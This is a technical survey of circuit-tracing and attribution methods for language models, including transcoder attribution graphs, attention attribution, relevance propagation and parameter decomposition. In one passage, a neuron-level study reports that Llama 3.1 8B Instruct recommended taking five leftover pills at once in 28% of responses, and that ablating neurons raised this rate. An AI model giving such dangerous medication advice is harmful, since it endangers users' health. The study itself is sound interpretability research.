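Attention fits the same scheme because it is linear once its pattern is frozen. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) points out that transcoders and frozen attention form a strictly linear graph for a given input, so finding and evaluating a circuit takes one forward and one backward pass.

A transcoder only approximates the layer it replaces. In one test, GPT-2 Small had to complete "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. The researchers kept only the most variable features of the transcoder for layer 10, or the most variable neurons of the original layer, and set the rest to zero. With fewer than 24 units, the features did better than the neurons. Adding the 24th feature, which raised all years about equally, sharply reduced performance. Even the complete transcoder did not match the original model.

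### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues use cross-layer transcoders. A feature in this design takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the reconstructed MLP output at that layer and every later one. With $a^{k}$ for the feature activations at layer $k$, the reconstructed output of layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\, a^{k}.$$

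Cross-layer transcoders are meant to shorten the graphs. Models often amplify the same information over many layers, and a separate transcoder for each layer represents every step as a new feature. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a path of seven Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer version reduced them to features in layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read but can misrepresent the original computation. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other over several layers, which the cross-layer graph cannot show.

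Replacing every MLP layer with its reconstruction gives what Ameisen and colleagues call the replacement model. In an 18-layer research model, the version with 10 million features chose the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts. (They left out prompts that the original answered incorrectly or with more than 80% confidence.) Errors in one layer distort the input to the next, so they accumulate. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore build a local replacement model with three changes to the original:

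1. Each MLP output becomes the transcoder's reconstruction plus an error vector, which is the difference between the real output and the reconstruction on this prompt.
2. The attention patterns keep the values they have in the original model on this prompt.
3. The normalisation denominators also keep their original values.

The local replacement model has exactly the same activations and logits as the original model on this prompt. They would match even if the transcoder had no features, because the error vectors would then contain the entire MLP output. The match is therefore not evidence that the transcoder approximates the MLP well.

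The graph has nodes for the prompt's token embeddings, the active features at each position, the error vectors and the output logits. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so any path traced back to an error node stops there without an explanation. An edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ has the score

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is called the virtual weight. It equals the derivative of the target's preactivation with respect to $a_s$, with stop-gradients on all the nonlinear parts. Written out in terms of weights, it is

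$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} (d_s^{\,\ell})^{\top} J^{\,\ell \to t}\, e_t.$$

Here $\ell_s$ and $\ell_t$ are the layers of the source and target features, $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is the vector that the source adds at layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the target's encoder vector. The matrix $J^{\,\ell \to t}$ sums over every route from layer $\ell$ to the target through attention heads and residual connections.

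Suppose a source $s$ at an earlier token has activation 4 and adds the vector $(0.5, 0.2)$ at a single layer. One head attends from the target's position to that token with weight 0.5, and its matrix turns $(x, y)$ into $(2x, 0)$. The target's encoder vector is $(1.5, -1)$. Ignoring normalisation, the head turns the source's vector into $(1, 0)$, whose dot product with the encoder vector is 1.5. The virtual weight is $0.5 \times 1.5 = 0.75$, and the edge is $4 \times 0.75 = 3$. The table adds three more sources for the same target.

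| Source | Activation | Virtual weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature $s$, earlier token | 4 | 0.75 | 3.0 |
| Feature $u$, same earlier token, same head | 5 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Feature $v$, target's own token | 3 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Error node | – | – | 0.5 |
| **Target's preactivation** | | | **4.0** |

The sum is exact for the preactivation but not for the activation. Ameisen and colleagues use the JumpReLU activation function, which returns zero below a threshold and leaves larger values unchanged. If the threshold is 1.5, the target's activation is 4. Deleting $s$ lowers the preactivation to 1, which is below the threshold, so the activation falls by 4 although the edge is 3.

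One backward pass from a target gives all its incoming edges, so the compute needed for a graph grows in proportion to the number of active features. The passes start from the logits of candidate next tokens. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the only output node is "DAG", but a graph can include several logits. After "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", basketball features have positive edges to the "basketball" logit and negative edges to the "football" logit. To rank nodes by overall importance, Ameisen and colleagues weight each logit by the probability of its token, so they do not have to pick a wrong answer for comparison.

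They then prune the graph by absolute influence on the logits, which typically removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by 20%. Finally, they group features with similar roles by hand. In the simplified graph for "DAG", each of the three words has a path to features that promote its first letter in the right place, and from there to features that promote the whole acronym.

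### Testing the graphs by intervention

Because the graph describes a substitute model, Ameisen and colleagues tested it by changing features in the original model. They recalculated the MLP outputs up to a chosen layer with the changed features, held those outputs fixed, and let the later layers respond. They usually reversed the sign of a whole group of features. In the acronym example, suppressing the features for a word also suppressed the features for its initial letter, as expected from the graph.

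The results for addition were more mixed. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "calc: 36+59=" with 95, and its graph has separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for the last digit of 36 changed the answer to 98, which is about the same size but ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the last digit of 59 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

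Several aspects of these experiments make agreement easier to obtain. The researchers chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect, and they sometimes had to push features well below zero to change the output. They also kept the attention patterns fixed during the interventions, so the tests could not detect errors caused by freezing attention. Direct edges are almost certain to pass, because changing a source changes the target's input through the same fixed weights that define the edge. The tests are more informative about whether the effect continues through further features to the output, as the graph implies.

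In a broader test on 20 prompts, the researchers deleted each feature in turn and measured how much the activations of later features changed. The size of the change had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence calculated from the graph, including influence through paths of several features. This influence also predicted a deletion's effect on the output better than direct edges or activation size did. These comparisons ignore signs, and a rank correlation can be high even if the predicted sizes are wrong.

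The last test applied the same disturbance to the local replacement model and the original, then compared the changes it caused. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, so about 64% of the squared size of the real change lay along the predicted direction. The agreement weakened over further layers, so a graph is more reliable for effects over a few layers than for a long chain from the prompt to the answer. The sizes of the changes diverged much more than their directions, and larger transcoders did slightly worse.

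Researchers have since adapted the method to models that handle images, with interventions that provide evidence of varying strength. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) built graphs for Gemma-3-4B-it, which takes both images and text. They ran their interventions on a version of the model with transcoders in place of its MLP layers, so the experiments mainly test that version rather than the original model. They judged the results qualitatively.

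Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (*DifFRACT*, 2026) studied FLUX.1, which generates an image from a prompt by removing noise in several steps. Each graph explains one feature at one of these steps, not the whole image. They ran ten of their intervention experiments on sets of prompts and had annotators compare the images without knowing which came from the altered model. Intervening on features chosen from a graph corrected the model's preference for a particular colour more often than intervening on the target feature alone, and destroyed the object less often than intervening on features chosen because they were active together. This is better evidence that the graphs help select useful interventions, though an intervention can work even if some edges in the graph are wrong.

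### Error nodes and the two scores

Error nodes can dominate a graph when a prompt is unlike the transcoder's training data. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model refused a request for malware written with scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show which parts of the request led to the refusal.

Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. Both use the absolute values of the edge weights, rescaled so that the inputs to each node sum to 1. Every path traced backwards from the logits ends at either a token embedding or an error node, and the replacement score is the share of the total path weight that ends at embeddings. The completeness score gives partial credit by measuring how much of the input to the important nodes doesn't come from error nodes.

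Suppose a logit gets 80% of its input from a feature and 20% from an error node, and the feature gets half of its input from an embedding and half from another error node. The replacement score is $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$. The completeness score lies between 0.5 and 0.8 because it averages the share of non-error input across the two nodes. Long paths lower the replacement score in particular because an error can enter at every step.

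This may be why cross-layer transcoders improved the replacement score much more than the completeness score on an example Ameisen and colleagues took from patent text. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for open models, and *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) added open software for training cross-layer transcoders. The table compares their scores.

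| Transcoder | Model | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-layer, Ameisen and colleagues | 18-layer research model, one prompt | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Cross-layer, Ameisen and colleagues | 18-layer research model, same prompt | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Cross-layer, Draye and colleagues | GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B | about 0.8 | about 0.95 |

The higher scores in the last row do not show that the newer transcoders are better, because the models and prompts differ. Draye and colleagues also tried to train directly for the replacement score, but the results were unstable and noisy.

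Neither score measures whether the substitute works the same way as the original. A transcoder could reproduce every activation on its training data by a different mechanism, and its graphs would then have high scores but misleading edges. In the 18-layer model, larger transcoders had smaller reconstruction errors but responded slightly less like the original when the researchers perturbed them.

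A graph of active features can be complete by both measures and still omit a cause. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that promote declining to answer, and features for familiar people suppress them. When the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, the suppressed features are inactive, so they do not appear in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", so a contrast input is still useful for this kind of mechanism.

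### What frozen attention hides

The most serious objection to these graphs is that they hold the attention patterns fixed. In the worked example, the edge from $s$ is 3, assuming the attention weight stays at 0.5. But $s$ may be part of the reason the head attends to that token. Suppose deleting $s$ lowers the weight to 0.1. The contribution of $u$, which passes through the same head, then falls from 2 to 0.4. Ignoring whatever the head picks up elsewhere, the target's preactivation drops by 4.6, but the edge from $s$ is only 3.

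In some cases the missing part is the whole explanation. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has strong edges from the first "Sally" to the output, which show that the model copied the name but not why it attended to that name. Ameisen and colleagues found the same problem with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options, but did not show how the model knew that option B was correct. They describe their graphs as "essentially useless" in many such cases.

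### Attribution through queries and keys

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to explain where heads attend. A head compares a query, computed from the stream vector $x_q$ at the current position, with a key, computed from the vector $x_k$ at the position it might attend to. Before the softmax function turns them into attention weights, the scores have the form

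$$\text{score} = x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k,$$

where $W_{QK}$ is a fixed matrix. Replacing each stream vector with its sparse-autoencoder expansion, in which feature vectors $v$ have activations $a$, and multiplying out the two sums gives

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, a_j\, \big(v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j\big) + \text{terms with a constant or an error},$$

with $i$ running over the features at the query position and $j$ over those at the key position.

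The decomposition is exact, but each term belongs to a pair of features. If $a_i = 2$, $a_j = 3$ and the product in brackets is 0.5, the pair contributes 3 to the score. As with any product, separate gradient scores would credit each feature with the full 3. Scoring pairs avoids this double counting but produces far more terms. With 100 active features at each position, each head has 10,000 feature pairs for every two positions.

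The researchers also need to know which heads carry an edge. In a graph of transcoder features, an edge can pass through a chain of heads, and the number of possible chains grows exponentially with the number of layers between its ends. Kamath and colleagues therefore put sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and draw edges only between neighbouring layers. The part of an edge that passes through attention is then a simple sum over heads:

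$$\sum_h a_s\, a_t\, \big(v_t^{\top} O_h V_h\, v_s\big)\, \alpha_h(p_s, p_t),$$

where $O_h V_h$ is the matrix by which head $h$ transforms what it moves, and $\alpha_h(p_s, p_t)$ is its attention weight between the two positions.

This solution loses part of the exactness that motivated the approach, because residual-stream features do not replace the MLP layers. Edges through those layers therefore depend on ordinary gradients of a nonlinear function. Kamath and colleagues warn that these edges may be hard to interpret or specific to one prompt. They considered replacing the attention layers instead, or training autoencoders on the attention outputs, but both led to larger reconstruction errors.

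On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the new scores showed that the relevant heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. To test this, the researchers suppressed the features for an aunt's or uncle's name at the first "Sally", but only where these heads compute their attention scores. The model then predicted common names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally". The intervention covered about 3–10% of all heads. When the researchers froze the attention patterns of the other heads, intervening on fewer than half as many was enough, which suggests that later heads normally compensate for the change.

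A question about bananas shows most clearly what the earlier graphs lacked. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, features on the word "banana" feed into the features that lead to the answer, and differences between these source features do not explain the different answers. The edges run through different attention heads in the two cases. Banana and yellow together raise the attention scores of one set of heads and lower those of another, while banana and red have the opposite effect. Replacing a yellow feature with a red one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

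For the multiple-choice question, the scores pointed to heads that attend to tokens with a "correct answer" feature, and steering experiments supported this. Error nodes hid the inputs this feature receives from other tokens, so its computation could not be fully traced.

The method also explains attention scores rather than attention weights, which depend on how the scores at different positions compare. If two positions have scores of 4 and 2, softmax gives them weights of about 88% and 12%. A pair of features that adds 3 to both scores leaves the weights unchanged, even though it may be the largest term in each sum. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the terms at every position, but they have no automatic way to find the ones that determine how attention is divided between positions. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* searches for a small number of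 interpretable directions along which queries and keys match, instead of listing pairs of features. Draye and colleagues still freeze the attention patterns in their software but plan to add attention attribution.

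## Causal importance as a conserved share of the output

Some researchers treat the output as a fixed quantity to divide among its causes. On this view, a rule for passing credit backwards through a network is good if it conserves credit, meaning that the scores in every layer add up to the output. Bach and colleagues introduced layer-wise relevance propagation in 2015 to explain image classifiers pixel by pixel, and they designed its rules around conservation. The method starts with the value of the output and distributes it backwards one layer at a time. The amount that reaches a node is the node's relevance.

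### The basic rule

Suppose node $j$ adds up its inputs and a bias, $z_j = \sum_i z_{ij} + b_j$, where $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$ is the activation of input $i$ times a weight. If $j$ has relevance $R_j$, each input receives the share $z_{ij}/z_j$ of it:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j.$$

The bias receives the share $b_j/z_j$, so the shares sum to 1.

In a ReLU network, this rule gives the same scores as gradient times activation. To see why, let $g_j = \partial m/\partial a_j$ and suppose that $R_j = a_j g_j$ for every node in one layer. This holds at the output, where the relevance is $m$ and the derivative is 1. If the ReLU of node $j$ is active, then $a_j = z_j$, and input $i$ receives

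$$\frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\, z_j\, g_j = a_i w_{ij} g_j.$$

If the ReLU is inactive, $a_j$ and $R_j$ are zero and nothing flows back, which matches the ReLU's zero derivative. Summing over $j$ gives $a_i\,\partial m/\partial a_i$ by the chain rule. The equality therefore holds one layer further down, and repeating the argument extends it to all layers. It also covers biases if we treat each one as the weight on an input that always equals 1.

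For example, let $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$ feed two units, $h_1 = \text{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2 + 1)$ and $h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - 3x_2)$, with output $m = 3h_1 + 2h_2 - 2$. Then $h_1 = 4$, $h_2 = 0$ and $m = 10$. The output's relevance of 10 splits into 12 for $h_1$ and −2 for the bias. The terms summed in $h_1$ are 4 from $x_1$, −1 from $x_2$ and 1 from the bias, so its relevance of 12 splits proportionally into 12, −3 and 3. The gradients with respect to $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 6 and −3, and multiplying them by the inputs gives the same input scores. A share can be negative, as for $x_2$, or larger than the whole, as for $x_1$.

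The two inputs together receive only 9 of the 10, because the other 1 goes to the biases. Leaving the biases out of the denominators would give their share to the inputs. The scores would then be 13.3 and −3.3, which add up to 10 but no longer equal gradient times activation.

### Where ordinary gradients break conservation

Transformers contain operations for which gradient times activation does not conserve credit. Normalisation is the most extreme case. Multiplying the whole stream vector by a positive constant leaves its normalised version unchanged, so the scores of its entries must sum to zero. If the vector is $(3, 4)$ and the metric is the first entry after scaling to length 1, the metric is 0.6, but the scores are 0.384 and −0.384. With a stop-gradient on the length, the scores are 0.6 and 0.

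Smooth activation functions can even reverse the sign of an attribution. SiLU multiplies its input by $\sigma(x)$, a number between 0 and 1, so $f(x) = x\,\sigma(x)$. At $x = -2$ its value is −0.24 and its slope is −0.09, so gradient times activation gives +0.18. Treating $\sigma(x)$ as a constant gives the correct value, −0.24.

Many recent models also have gated MLP layers, which multiply two vectors computed from the same stream. The product rule gives each factor full credit, so the total doubles. Attention multiplies weights by values. The values already receive full credit for the product, and the ordinary gradient adds more credit through the softmax.

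*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) lists a replacement rule for each operation. These rules change only the backward pass, so the model's output stays the same.

| Operation | Effect of the ordinary gradient | Replacement rule | Models in which they used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | Conserves credit, counting biases | 0-rule: the basic rule above | All |
| Normalisation | Credit cancels | LN-rule: hold the denominator constant | All |
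| GELU or SiLU | Credit differs from the function's value | Identity-rule: hold the ratio of output to input constant | All |
| Multiplicative gate | Credit doubles | Half-rule: halve the gradient | Qwen2 and Gemma2 |
| Attention | Extra credit flows through the softmax | AH-rule: hold the attention pattern constant | None |

With these rules, each of the model's original neurons acts as a fixed multiplier on the prompt. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did not apply the attention rule, so their experiments do not strictly conserve credit.

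### Relevance patching

Their method, relevance patching or RelP, is attribution patching with a different slope. If $\rho$ is the coefficient that turns a node's activation into its relevance, $R = a \cdot \rho$, the estimated effect of a swap is

$$\hat{E}(a) = (a_{\text{contrast}} - a_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \rho_{\text{clean}}.$$

This takes two forward passes and one backward pass, as before. Conservation applies to $a \cdot \rho$ but not to the product of $\rho$ and the difference, so RelP scores do not generally add up to the output.

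Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared estimates from attribution patching (AtP) and RelP with the effects of real activation patching on 100 pairs of indirect-object prompts. The table gives each method's correlation with the real effects.

| Model | MLP outputs: AtP | RelP | Residual stream: AtP | RelP | Attention outputs: AtP | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
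| GPT-2 Medium | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.97 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

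RelP did better than attribution patching in 23 of the 24 comparisons, all except attention outputs in GPT-2 Small. The gain was largest for MLP outputs. In GPT-2 Large, the estimates from attribution patching had almost no correlation with the real effects, while RelP's had a correlation of 0.96. RelP also followed the real effects much more closely in the residual stream and the first MLP layer of GPT-2 Small, where Nanda had found attribution patching unreliable. Attention outputs left less room for improvement because attribution patching already predicted their effects well in most models.

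These results cover only one task. In Qwen2-7B, the largest model, correlations of 0.55 to 0.62 mean that RelP accounts for only 30–39% of the variance in the real effects. Correlation also ignores scale, so estimates twice as large as the real effects could still have a correlation of 1. RelP's rules depend on the architecture, so researchers have to choose new ones for each type of model.

### When attention scores compensate for one another

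Holding the attention pattern constant conserves credit but discards the reasons a head attends where it does. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes a different problem, caused by keeping the softmax in the backward pass. Suppose a head gives three positions attention scores of 4, 4 and 0, and their values are 1, 1 and 0. The softmax weights are about 0.495, 0.495 and 0.009, and the output is 0.99. Removing either of the first two positions shifts nearly all its weight to the other, so the output only drops to 0.98. Removing both reduces the output to zero. This is the same redundancy as in the earlier example of an output $a + b - ab$, but it arises inside a single softmax.

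The gradient misses the importance of both positions. Let $c_j$ be the attention score of position $j$, $s_j$ its weight, and $g_j = \partial m/\partial s_j$. Then

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial c_j} = s_j \sum_{k \neq j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k).$$

Raising one position's score increases that position's weight and lowers the others. If all positions with substantial weight contribute equally to the metric, the differences $g_j - g_k$ between them are zero, and only positions with negligible weight remain in the sum. In the example, with the head's output as the metric, the gradient for the first score is about 0.0045. Both weights are close to one half, so this small gradient is not caused by the saturation that AtP* addresses.

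Edin and colleagues looked for this pattern among the most influential attention weights in several language models. They found it in every input, on average 65 to 1,200 times across models and datasets, though the count depends on the thresholds they chose. In these cases, removing the two largest scores together changed the output more than removing each separately and adding the two changes.

Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), keeps the formula of edge attribution patching and changes the backward pass in three ways:

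1. It recomputes the softmax with all scores divided by 2. This flattens the weights to about 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06 in the example, so the third position counts for more and the gradient rises to 0.030, leaving aside a constant factor.
2. It holds the normalisation denominators constant.
3. It halves the gradient at three products: queries with keys, attention weights with values, and the two factors of a gated MLP.

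Edin and colleagues justify the halving with an example in which an input of 3 produces a query of 12 and a key of 15, whose product is 180. Deleting the input would remove the whole product, but the ordinary gradient predicts a drop of 360. Halving corrects this only because the input affects both factors. If it affected only the query, the ordinary gradient would correctly give 180 and the halved one would give 90. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that dividing by 2 is a coarse correction, because a component may affect one factor more than the other.

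The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark is a public set of tasks for comparing circuits. One of its metrics averages faithfulness over circuits of different sizes. On this metric, the GIM paper reports an average score of 2.13 for GIM, against 1.56 for the best version of edge attribution patching with integrated gradients and 0.93 for the ordinary version. GIM had the highest score in 10 of 11 combinations of model and task. Scores can exceed 1 because a circuit can outperform the full model by leaving out edges that lower the metric.

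A second metric measures how far a circuit's behaviour is from the full model's, so lower is better. GIM and integrated gradients tied at 0.07, and ordinary edge attribution patching scored 0.08. Edin and colleagues object that this metric ranks edges by absolute score and penalises a method for correctly finding harmful edges. Even so, the two results suggest that GIM is mainly better at separating helpful edges from harmful ones, and not clearly better at finding a circuit that behaves like the model.

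The new softmax rule also seems to contribute less than the two older corrections. Edin and colleagues scored the input tokens of yes/no questions, then measured how much the output of Gemma-2 2B changed as they removed the highest-scoring tokens. The result was 0.59 with all three corrections, 0.53 without the softmax rule, 0.37 without constant denominators, and 0.09 without the halving. The softmax rule usually made the smallest difference for other models and datasets too.

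### Graphs of neurons and long prompts

The RelP rules make the original neurons behave linearly on a given prompt, so researchers can build attribution graphs without transcoders or error nodes. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, about 200 neurons were enough for almost perfect faithfulness on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Part of the improvement over earlier neuron circuits came from using the activations inside the MLP layers as nodes, which gave circuits about 100 times smaller than using the entries of the layers' output vectors.

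Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, use this method to build graphs and describe them automatically. They hold the attention patterns constant too, so that at every layer

$$\sum_t \sum_d h_{t,d}\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial h_{t,d}} = m,$$

where $h_{t,d}$ is entry $d$ of the residual stream at position $t$. The sum covers the entire stream. The neurons of one layer supply only part of it, so the scores of the neurons in a graph need not add up to the output.

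The researchers attribute the sum of the five largest logits to individual neurons and keep those whose scores exceed 0.5% of that sum in the graph. To score an edge, they multiply the source neuron's activation by the gradient of the target neuron with respect to it, holding the MLP layers in between constant so that the score measures only the direct effect. They then group neurons that receive credit from similar tokens and affect similar logits, and a language model labels each group.

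Arora and colleagues tested the groups by changing their neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin" with a probability of 96.5%. Switching off a group labelled "capital city first token" changed the top answer to "Texas", at 93.4%. Switching off the "Dallas Texas" group lowered the probability of "Austin" to 52.7%. Most other groups had little effect.

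The results were less consistent for a prompt that sometimes leads the model to recommend taking five leftover pills at once. The unmodified model gave harmful advice in 28% of responses. Switching off 13 neurons that respond to the word "pills" raised this to 88%, and doubling the activations of 23 neurons that respond to "ridiculous" raised it to 90%, though both changes also made more responses incoherent. Both effects were in the direction predicted by how attribution varied with harmful answers across variants of the prompt. For two other groups, attribution was higher on variants with fewer harmful answers, which suggests that these neurons prevent such answers, but switching off either group reduced harmful answers to zero.

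*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses larger nodes for long prompts, which average more than 12,000 tokens on one benchmark. Each node is the whole residual stream at one position and layer, and its relevance is the sum of the relevance of its entries. The paper studies benchmark failures and explains the logit difference between a wrong token and a better alternative.

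One backward pass gives the relevance of every node but does not show how much each node passed to each node in the layer below. Recovering these edge values requires a separate backward calculation for every target. Tan and colleagues process many targets in a single batched pass and drop those with little relevance. They can then examine selected parts of the graph neuron by neuron, although their study stays at the coarser level.

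Comparing the wrong token with an alternative provides a contrast without a second prompt, but suitable pairs are hard to find. Tan and colleagues required that substituting the alternative lead the model to a correct answer and that the two tokens' logits differ by more than 1. Only 17–41% of failures, depending on the benchmark, yielded a usable pair. They found the attributions informative for some of these failures but not others.

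### Accounting and intervention

The main objection to this view is that conservation only requires the scores to sum to the output, which doesn't ensure that they predict the effect of an intervention. Dividing the output equally among all the nodes in a layer would conserve it, whatever the nodes did. In the ReLU example, both ways of handling biases conserved the output, but neither predicts the effect of deleting $x_2$. The deletion activates $h_2$, which had no relevance, and raises the output from 10 to 17. The effect of $x_2$ is therefore −7, but its score is −3 or −3.3.

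No rule can remove this conflict in general. In the earlier example of an output $ab$ with both factors equal to 1, the effects of deleting each factor separately sum to 2, but conserved shares must sum to 1. Halving the gradient gives each factor 0.5, which is a reasonable division of the output but only half the effect of deleting either factor.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues judge their rules by their agreement with activation patching, which would make conservation useful for predicting the effects of interventions. Their correlations are good evidence that the rules predict the effects of patching better than ordinary gradients do, but weaker evidence that conservation is the reason, because the experiments left out the attention rule and multiplied the coefficients by activation differences.

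A more direct explanation is that the rules use better slopes. Holding $\sigma(x)$ constant in a SiLU replaces the slope at one point with the average slope between zero and that point, which gives the exact effect of setting the function's input to zero. Treating normalisation denominators as constant is accurate when a swap changes the direction of the stream vector but not its length. The experiments do not compare RelP with rules that conserve credit equally well but divide it differently, a comparison that would help to separate the two explanations.

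When conservation and predictive accuracy conflict, researchers tend to give up conservation. Tan and colleagues chose AttnLRP, a variant for transformers, because it had been more faithful in earlier tests, even though it relaxes strict conservation. Edin and colleagues chose their softmax rule by experiment, based on how well it approximated the effect of removing several scores together.

Agreement with patching justifies a rule only for the kind of patch used in the comparison. Patching one node at a time gives redundant attention scores almost no importance, whereas GIM is designed to give them more. Edin and colleagues say that the right approach depends on whether the change under study would alter several interacting scores or just one. GIM is built on the assumption that the change always alters all of them, which they acknowledge may be false for some inputs and models.

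## Causal importance as what cannot be removed

Patching one node at a time can miss redundant nodes, so researchers in parameter decomposition test combinations. They consider a part of a network causally important on an input if it cannot be removed without changing the output. All other parts must be removable in any combination and by any amount without changing the output. Gradients describe how strongly the important parts affect one another, but they are not used to decide which parts are important.

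Testing every combination is much stricter than removing all the supposedly unimportant parts at once. Suppose a model has to choose between "her" and "his", and the logit for "her" minus the logit for "his" is $3 - x + y$. Node $x$ promotes "his", node $y$ cancels it, and both equal 4. The difference is 3 whether we keep both nodes or remove both. But removing only $y$ lowers it to −1, so the model chooses "his", and removing only $x$ raises it to 7. Neither node seems important if we only try removing the two together, but we have to keep both if the difference must stay at 3 for every combination.

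Redundant nodes, such as those in the earlier example of an output $a + b - ab$, get a different result. Keeping either node is enough, so one of them must count as important, but the test does not determine which. Importance in this sense is a property of a whole set of parts, and more than one set can pass the test.

### From gradients to ablations

Attribution-based parameter decomposition, which Braun and colleagues introduced in 2025, was the first method of this kind, and it used gradients to find the important parts. It writes the network's weights as a sum of components, each with as many parameters as the whole network. For each input, the method ranks the components by gradient attribution, then runs a second forward pass with only the top $k$. Training makes this pass reproduce the original output and makes each component simple.

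In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) list three problems with this method. It needs a lot of memory, because every component is as large as the network. It requires choosing $k$ in advance, and even in toy models it found the right mechanisms only for a narrow range of settings. It also relies on gradient attributions, which they consider a poor approximation to causal importance. They cite Syed and colleagues, whose estimates poorly matched the effects of real patches on the docstring task. Errors matter more in this method than in attribution patching, because the ranking determines which components are used in the second pass and so influences what they learn.

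The replacement, stochastic parameter decomposition, drops both the ranking and the full-size components. It splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents,

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top},$$

where $V_c$ is the input direction and $U_c$ the output direction. A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns. For every subcomponent, a small auxiliary network predicts a causal importance value $g_c$ between 0 and 1 on each input. Training then multiplies the subcomponent by a mask

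$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c,$$

with $r_c$ drawn at random between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with $g_c = 1$ always keeps its full strength. With $g_c = 0.3$ it can have any strength from 30% to 100%, and with $g_c = 0$ it can disappear altogether.

The masked network has to give nearly the same output as the original, which pushes $g_c$ up for anything needed to produce that output, while a penalty on the values pushes all the others towards zero. Bushnaq and colleagues recovered the known mechanisms of several toy models in this way, including two on which the gradient-based method had performed poorly.

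### Searching for the worst mask

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, mainly the work of researchers at Goodfire, extends the approach to a real but very small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, 28 million of them outside the embedding. The main change is to use an adversary in choosing the masks. Random masks test the average case, and the researchers found that in the worst case, decompositions trained without an adversary could produce output worse than random under some permitted masks.

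They therefore added a search, in which an optimiser adjusts the values $r_c$ by gradient ascent to maximise the KL divergence between the masked and original outputs. Training then changes the subcomponents and the importance values to reduce this divergence. The search uses gradients only to find harmful masks. A real forward pass measures the harm, so a weak search may miss a harmful mask, but it cannot overstate the harm of the masks it finds.

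The paper uses an extreme case to explain why the unimportant parts must be removable in any combination. A decomposition could have one component for every training input. Each component would produce the right output on its own input, where its importance is 1, and have an importance of 0 everywhere else. Switching off all the unimportant components together would give perfect output on every training input, even though the components are only a lookup table and don't explain how the model works. Partial masks expose this problem because they switch some of the other components back on, which ruins the output.

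*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports an experiment that supports this argument. Across decompositions trained with between half and four times the original number of available subcomponents, the number in use hardly changed. Transcoders in the same comparison used more features as their dictionaries grew, splitting broad features into narrower ones. The strict requirement should also make it possible to combine explanations of single prompts. If one set of subcomponents is enough on one prompt and another set is enough on a second, their union should be enough on both.

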